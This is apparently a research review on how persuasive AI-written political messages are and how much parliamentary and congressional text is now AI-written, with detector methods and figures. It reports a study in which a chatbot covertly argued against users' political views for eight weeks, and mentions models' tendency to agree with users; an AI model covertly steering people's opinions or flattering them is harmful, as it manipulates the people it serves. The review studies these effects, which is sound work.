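Hui Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-generated messages can be used to persuade humans on policy issues* that messages from models based on GPT-3 changed opinions about as much as messages by ordinary people. Readers tended to think the models' messages came from a more logical, factual and dispassionate author, and the human messages from a more original one.

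The speeches that Savoy's models produced may have been much more positive because they were ceremonial, whereas Bai and colleagues needed policy arguments. Even so, Savoy thought GPT-3.5's addresses read like reports. Bai and colleagues' findings about perception are correlational, so they can't show that a dispassionate voice made the messages persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI outperforms human persuaders because it sounds more certain. The AI hedged less than people did, but it also used fewer intensifying words, and adjusting for these markers of conviction did not reduce its lead. The human persuaders did no better when they relied on stories, values or careful listening instead of facts. However, they chose their own approach, so the best storytellers may have faced a different persuasion task from the people who preferred facts.

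The same researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with professional fundraisers for donations to Save the Children. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more if they had talked to Claude and about 7 pence more if they had talked to a fundraiser. Claude's instructions were to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The result shows that concrete appeals can work very well, but the fundraisers did not have the same instructions, and nobody tested an abstract version.

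Tone might matter more for what people do than for what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to act politically. Something else must then be prompting people to act. It may be enthusiasm, because upbeat advertisements made people more willing to take part in politics, but these experiments do not isolate its effect.

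### Telling people that a message comes from AI

An early study suggested that people might reject political messages once they know a machine wrote them, in which case the wording would hardly matter. In *Large language models can argue in convincing ways about politics*, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling (2023) had people judge arguments by crowdworkers and by an open model from Meta. The model's arguments did at least as well when judges didn't know who had written them, but judges preferred the human arguments when they knew.

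Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes moved opinion by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as the work of AI or of a human expert did not change their effect, even though most people believed the labels.

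The two results are compatible because Palmer and Spirling asked which argument people preferred, while the later experiment measured whether participants' opinions changed. Someone can dislike the idea of an AI author and still find its point about student athletes convincing. Each study also used models and messages from one period, and attitudes to AI may have shifted between the two.

Knowing that a message comes from AI could make people more receptive to it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes four experiments on messages that argued for the other side of an issue. People who believed that the message came from AI were more open to the opposing position, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile towards those who held it. Zakary Tormala, one of the researchers, says the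 other effects follow from the initial openness. People may expect an AI to have less of a political agenda than a human opponent. If so, the benefit could disappear when a party puts its name on the message.

Telling people who wrote a message is different from warning them about the author's aims. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI's effect was 9.1 points when people were told it would try to change their minds and 10.9 points when they were not, a difference well within the range of chance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that a brief warning before the conversation gave some protection. A warning that teaches people what to watch for may help more than one that only states the AI's goal.

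These experiments don't show how voters would react on learning that a chatbot wrote a candidate's speech, because voters would also be learning something about the candidate.

### How long the effects last

The effects measured minutes after a conversation shrink over the following months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

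A larger obstacle is that few people will sit through a political argument unless they are paid to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, but for the third group this was followed by a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

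Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while one open conversation moved it by the equivalent of 21 points. Measured in standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, roughly a tenfold difference.

The covert chatbot had to wait for people to mention the policy, and they may rarely have done so. Its group may therefore have received less argument, as well as argument that was less obvious, so the result does not show that open persuasion is inherently better than subtle persuasion. In either case, a campaign's persuasive text has little effect if hardly anyone engages with it. Tadepalli similarly argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them.

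### A trial that would isolate tone

The simplest way to test the persuasive effect of a model's optimistic and abstract wording is to write four versions of each message that make the same case with the same facts. Every participant would first read the same neutral, one-line description of the proposal, which is to repair the Mill Street bridge.

| | Concrete | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic** | With these repairs, we can reopen the bridge and get ambulances to the hospital eleven minutes sooner. | With these repairs, we can restore a vital connection and bring emergency care eleven minutes closer. |
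| **Sober** | Without these repairs, the bridge will stay shut and ambulances will keep arriving eleven minutes later. | Without these repairs, a vital connection will stay broken and emergency care will remain eleven minutes further away. |

A fifth group would read something unrelated to show how much the messages persuade overall. The political messages should be about 200 words long, like those in the 2025 experiments. Before the trial, readers who don't know its purpose should confirm that the versions differ in tone and concreteness but not in how much evidence they contain.

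The trial would have to be large because the likely effects are small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each side of a comparison needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their answers. Asking people for their opinion beforehand and adjusting for it makes $\sigma$ smaller. If that brings it down to 15 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 3,500 people on each side, or 7,000 across the four versions. Everybody counts towards both comparisons, because half of the readers see optimistic messages and half see concrete ones.

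That total assumes that tone has the same effect on every issue, which is unlikely. If the trial covered 100 issues and the true effect of tone varied between them with a standard deviation of 2 points, the researchers would need about 10,000 readers to reach a conclusion about issues in general, plus perhaps 2,500 in the control group. This is feasible, since the 2025 experiments were several times larger. Detecting a 1-point difference between the effect of optimism in concrete messages and its effect in abstract ones would take about four times as many people.

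Researchers could add national symbols as a third feature by mentioning America or freedom in half of the messages, and the main comparisons would need no more participants. They should also ask participants what they think of the speaker, give them a chance to act, such as by signing a petition, and repeat the opinion question a month later. A current model should write the messages. Including its unedited draft as another version would show whether its default wording is more or less persuasive than the alternatives.

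## AI-written text in parliaments, campaigns and online debate

Text written by language models reaches the public through parliaments and campaigns, and its share is growing. AI-text detectors flag 2 to 27 per cent of the most recent parliamentary texts, depending on the country, the kind of text and the detector. These figures don't show whether politicians now sound more optimistic or patriotic, because detectors don't measure tone. The closest evidence on tone comes from Reddit, where political comments became very slightly less hostile after ChatGPT's release, though ChatGPT may not have been the cause.

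Politicians occasionally reveal by accident that they used AI to write a speech. In July 2026 Bill Oliver, a legislator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, read out the words "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section" in the middle of a speech, as Beschizza reports in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all* (2026). Such slips are too rare to show how common AI-written speeches are, so researchers look for statistical traces of AI writing instead.

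### A detector that adds up words

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built a detector whose decisions anyone can check. Each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, has a weight, which is positive if models use it more and negative if people do. The detector adds up the weights of everything in a text:

$$s = \alpha + \sum_i w_i f_i.$$

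Here $f_i$ is how often word or pair $i$ occurs, $w_i$ is its weight and $\alpha$ is a constant. If $s$ is zero or more, the detector labels the text as generated.

Each weight starts from simple counts. If a word occurs $c_1$ times in the generated training texts and $c_0$ times in the human ones, its starting weight is

$$w = \frac{c_1 - c_0}{c_1 + c_0}.$$

A word with 90 uses by models and 10 by people would start with a weight of 0.8. The program then classifies all the training texts. It lowers the weights of words that led it to flag human texts, raises the weights of words in generated texts it missed, and repeats.

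To match the topics of the human and generated training texts, Suvanto and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summarise 1,400 English and 1,400 Swedish texts from 2014 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Gemini then wrote new texts from all the Swedish summaries and half of the English ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote texts from the other half. The detector correctly classified 95 per cent of the English paragraphs and 97 per cent of the Swedish paragraphs held back from training.

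One generated sentence in the study says that the government will work with partners to uphold the country's values, promote peace and stability, and play a constructive role in discussions. The detector gave it a score of 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which people write more often, lowered the score to 8.8. Replacing several more words with synonyms lowered it to 2.9, which was still high enough for the detector to flag the sentence. A politician would therefore have to rewrite a text quite heavily to escape detection.

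The team applied the detector to 4,209 British written statements, which ministers use to put announcements on the record, and 13,565 Swedish motions, which are proposals by members of parliament. The texts date from 2021 to April 2026.

| UK: year | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Sweden: session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
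| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the flags in the earliest period for each country are almost certainly false alarms. Only one whole text per country was flagged in that period. Checking paragraphs separately produces more false alarms because each paragraph is another chance for a mistake. If each of 12 paragraphs has a 0.2 per cent chance of a false alarm, the text has a 2.4 per cent chance of at least one.

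The early rates make it possible to correct the later ones. If the detector flags a share $q$ of texts, has a false alarm rate of $f$ and catches a share $c$ of the texts that really contain AI writing, the true share is

$$t = \frac{q - f}{c - f}.$$

The latest paragraph figures fall to 13.4 per cent for the UK and 8.5 per cent for Sweden if the detector catches all AI-written text, and rise to about 17 and 11 per cent if it catches only 80 per cent of it.

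The Swedish increase is more convincing than the British one because it is steady and appears in whole texts, where false alarms are very rare. The British jump in whole texts covers only four months, and 2.1 per cent is about six statements if ministers published at their usual rate. The British paragraph rate also rose by a percentage point between 2021 and 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. That rise could be chance, or human writing may have changed since the pre-2021 texts the detector was trained on, in which case some of the later increase also comes from that change.

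The detector may also overstate the growth because it was trained on text from recent models. It may miss text that politicians produced with the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which would make the early figures too low.

Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026) puts the number of Swedish motions written with AI help at around 300 in the latest session, with no significant differences between parties. The count excludes motions under 2,000 characters, which make up more than half of those submitted. The university also reports no significant difference between British and Swedish parliamentarians, but this comparison means little because ministers' statements and backbenchers' motions are such different texts.

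### Speeches in Canada, Wales and the United States

*MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that The Economist ran speeches, comments and questions of more than 100 words from several countries' legislatures through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged as much as 20 per cent of what members said in Canada's House of Commons in late 2025, the second-highest rate in the comparison. *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (Smith, 2026) reports that the rate was about the same in Australia and about half as high in the British House of Commons, and that the House of Lords had a higher rate than the Commons.

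Smith, a journalist who covers the Canadian Parliament, thinks the Canadian figure looks high. Party leaders' offices supply members with talking points and civil servants write some of their speeches, so a detector might mistake this rote language for a model's. This is plausible because stock phrases are predictable whoever writes them.

In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) reports a small study of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. He ran 600 extracts from its debates through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Half came from before ChatGPT's release and half from 2024 onwards, and he matched each later extract with an earlier one of similar length from the same type of business. Pangram flagged 43 of the later extracts as wholly or partly AI-generated and none of the earlier ones. Many of the earlier speeches were scripted too, and Allen remarks that members often just read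 out what a researcher had put in front of them.

There were no false alarms in 300 extracts, so the true rate is probably below 1 per cent, and false alarms would account for only about three of the 43. The rate could be higher in Canada, where the scripts may be more formulaic than in Wales.

Pangram flagged 1 per cent of the Senedd extracts from 2024–25, 15 per cent from early 2026 and 27 per cent from after the 2026 election. These percentages are consistent with groups of 100 extracts. If so, the first increase is far too large to be chance, but chance could just about explain the second. An election also brings in new members and staff, who may have different habits. Allen could test only speeches in English, because Pangram doesn't cover Welsh, and he did not choose the extracts to represent everything said in the Senedd.

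*Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record* (Gillham, 2026) analysed all 21,388 remarks of more than 100 words from the US Congress between January 2025 and mid-August 2026. An AI-text detector flagged 8.4 per cent of them in 2025 and 12.2 per cent in 2026. In 2026 the rate was 14.8 per cent in the House and 6.6 per cent in the Senate, and Republicans had higher rates than Democrats in both chambers. Of the 270 members with at least ten remarks that year, 80 had none flagged and 25 had more than 40 per cent flagged.

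Gillham runs Originality.ai, which sells the detector. The analysis includes no remarks from before ChatGPT, so the false alarm rate is unknown, though false alarms alone would not easily explain a rise of nearly half in a year.

The share of remarks that are generated can also differ widely from the share of words. If a member gives one generated speech of 900 words and makes nine unscripted remarks of 100 words each, 10 per cent of the remarks are generated but 50 per cent of the words are. The American figures count remarks, while the Canadian figure describes how much of what members said was flagged, so comparing them doesn't show which country's politicians use AI more.

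Official documents outside parliaments have lower rates of AI-written text. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources connected with government. The average share of text flagged as AI-written rose from near zero in 2021 to 5 per cent for the American sources and 7 per cent for the Chinese ones by 2026. Only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant sign of AI writing. White House science policy releases showed no sign of it, while *Military Review*, a US Army journal, reached 10 per cent. Pangram helped to fund the work.

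A flagged speech may still contain much of the politician's own work. The Conservative MP Luc Berthold told The Canadian Press that he uses AI for research and will keep a sentence "if the sentence is really good". He said it usually doesn't capture how he wants to express himself, because Quebecers "have a lot of emotion, and AI doesn't have any". If many politicians edit this way, their speeches may be less uniformly cheerful than the unedited drafts researchers have studied.

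### Stock phrases and long dashes

Counting a few words or marks that models overuse is simpler than running a detector. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* describes a count by the magazine Pimlico Journal, which found that phrases common in AI writing had become more frequent in speeches to the British Parliament. But politicians copy each other, so these phrases can spread without AI. The phrases that models overuse also change as models change, so a decline in the listed phrases wouldn't show that politicians had stopped using AI.

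In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) uses the em dash, set between two words without spaces, as a marker of AI-written text in 146,239 press releases from 480 congressional offices. The marker is useful in American press releases because journalistic style calls for spaces around a dash and standard keyboards have no key for it.

From 2021 to 2024, the releases contained 0.10 to 0.12 of these dashes per 1,000 characters. In 2025 the rate jumped to 0.22, and the share of releases with at least one dash rose to 25 per cent, from about 13 per cent in 2021–2023. The rate also rose from 0.10 to 0.19 between 2024 and 2025 in the 224 offices that published releases every year, so new offices don't explain the jump. Hyphens stayed about as common as before, so software was not just turning them into dashes.

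The release of ChatGPT does not easily explain the increase in dashes, because their use did not rise at the time and nearly all of the increase came more than two years later. Staff may have been slow to adopt AI, or newer models may use the dash more. But staff changes could also have contributed, since a new Congress began in January 2025 and even continuing offices may have hired new press secretaries after the election. Czuma had registered the analysis in advance, but the data failed one of the planned quality checks. The dash that follows the place name at the top of a release remained in about 5 per cent of the cleaned texts, above the limit of 2 per cent. Further tests suggest that this did not cause the increase, but he treats the result as exploratory.

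There is less public data on campaigns. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes an October 2026 New York Times article, published shortly before the US midterm elections, which reports that "money-strapped campaigns, eager for shortcuts" had rapidly adopted AI tools. Many of the candidates had not spoken publicly about using them. A campaign short of money may have nobody to rewrite a draft, so its website could be closer to a model's default style than a president's speech would be.

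### Political comments on Reddit

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, first released in January 2026, is the only one of these studies to measure something close to tone. It covers 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. To account for seasonal differences, the researchers measured the change from the three months before ChatGPT's release to the three months after, then compared it with the change over the same months a year earlier.

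The researchers measured political slant by comparing the phrases in each comment with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as Democratic and "illegal immigrants" as Republican. The scale runs from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). People who had leaned to either side moved 0.003 further in that direction. The researchers calculate that this shift, though small on the scale, would move a typical comment from either side into the most slanted 30 per cent on that side.

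Comments also became slightly less hostile. The hostility score, which measures how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", fell by about 0.004 from an average of roughly 0.5. Toxicity, a prediction of the share of readers who would call a comment toxic, fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.17. A reader would be unlikely to notice a drop this size. The researchers point out that it would move a typical comment into the least toxic fifth, but that is possible only because so many comments have nearly identical scores.

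The study found no notable change in anger, fear, surprise or sadness, the only emotions it tested. None of these is clearly positive, so comments could have become more hopeful or complimentary without affecting the result.

AI-written comments are also unlikely to have caused the drop in hostility. People who seldom commented showed the strongest signs of using ChatGPT, such as longer and more predictable comments, yet their toxicity did not clearly change. The decline was larger among frequent commenters, who showed little sign of using it. The researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments made everybody more civil, but this would have had to happen remarkably fast, within three months of ChatGPT's release. The US midterm elections are a simpler explanation. The three months before the release included the end of the campaign, while the same months of 2021 had no national election.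 The researchers checked that slant had not already shifted around the election, but hostility may well have fallen once it was over.

The study's method of identifying AI-assisted comments is also weak. The researchers used an old OpenAI detector, which gave the average comment only a 29 per cent chance of being human, although most of the sample dates from before ChatGPT. They therefore ranked the comments by score and treated the lowest 30 per cent as AI-assisted. Those comments moved further than others towards the views of the post they answered, which fits the tendency of models to agree with users. But people who echo a post may also write in a way that this detector misclassifies as AI.

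### Whether legislators' tone has changed

None of the parliamentary studies above scored speeches for optimism, symbolism or abstraction. The spread of AI writing makes a change in tone likely if politicians leave the drafts as they are, but the change would be small. If models write a share $a$ of the words, and their text contains $g$ percentage points more positive words than the text it replaces, the overall share of positive words rises by

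$$\Delta = a \times g.$$

Savoy's generated State of the Union addresses had a gap of about 3 points. If 12 per cent of a parliament's words came from drafts with the same gap, the overall share would rise by less than 0.4 points. Real presidents differ by up to 1.7 points, so a change of government or a recession could easily hide the effect of AI or be mistaken for it.

Comparing flagged speeches with unflagged ones introduces other problems, even if it seems to avoid this one. Detectors rely partly on vocabulary. The detector that Suvanto and colleagues built treats "constructive" as a strong sign of AI writing, so the texts it flags will contain more such words by design. Politicians may also use AI mainly for low-stakes speeches, such as tributes to retiring firefighters, which are cheerful whether or not AI writes them.

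A better study would follow the same offices over time and, within one kind of speech, compare those that start using AI with those that have not yet started. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers should identify when an office started by a sign unrelated to tone. The long dash would be a reasonable choice, ideally confirmed by asking the offices. Researchers could then score each office's texts with LIWC, the Symbolism list and concreteness ratings, and have people rate a sample. They could also easily check whether the words that the published detector associates with models, which are visible in its weights, tend to be positive or abstract.

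Texts from the same offices could show whether politicians are starting to sound alike. The intertextual distance between members of different parties should shrink if they all use the same few models. Distances within a party would be less informative, because members already share talking points. Politicians may also pick up a model's phrases by reading them, and the style could then spread to speeches that people write themselves.

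### Voters and disclosure

The surveys suggest that many voters are uneasy about politicians' use of AI, but they don't directly address speechwriting. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), cited by Suvanto and colleagues, studied attitudes to AI in parliamentary decisions and found that nearly half of British respondents did not support parliamentarians using AI assistants. In a Swedish survey cited by Chalmers University of Technology, 88 per cent were quite or very concerned that false information generated by AI could influence elections. People with that concern could still accept a member of parliament using a chatbot to polish a motion.

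Politicians have long relied on human speechwriters, so a useful survey would ask voters about help from both speechwriters and AI. If voters object equally to speeches written by an adviser and by a chatbot, their complaint is about authenticity in general. Disclosing the help could lose a politician some goodwill either way, even though labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive in the experiment Hedrih describes.

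Politicians rarely disclose that AI helped write a text. Suvanto and colleagues searched the British and Swedish texts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Claude" and "language model" and found no disclosures. In Congress, Gillham found two senators who mentioned using AI, but neither said it had drafted their remarks.

Most of the rules on AI-written text are voluntary. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. In its guidance, the British government asks its employees to label AI-generated content where possible. New European Union transparency rules took effect on August 2nd, 2026, but Chalmers University of Technology says they are rather vague and exempt cases where AI is used only for editing. The Canadian Press reports that Canada's Conservatives have no specific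 rules on AI-written speeches and that the New Democrats are developing a policy for MPs' offices.

Allen proposes that every member of the Senedd publish a short statement of how their office uses AI, whether for research, editing, whole speeches or not at all, and update it every few months. This would be more informative than a label on each speech, since the same label would cover a member who borrowed one sentence from an AI and a member who read out an entire AI draft. It would also give researchers a record of when each office started using AI, which they need to tell whether its tone changed afterwards.
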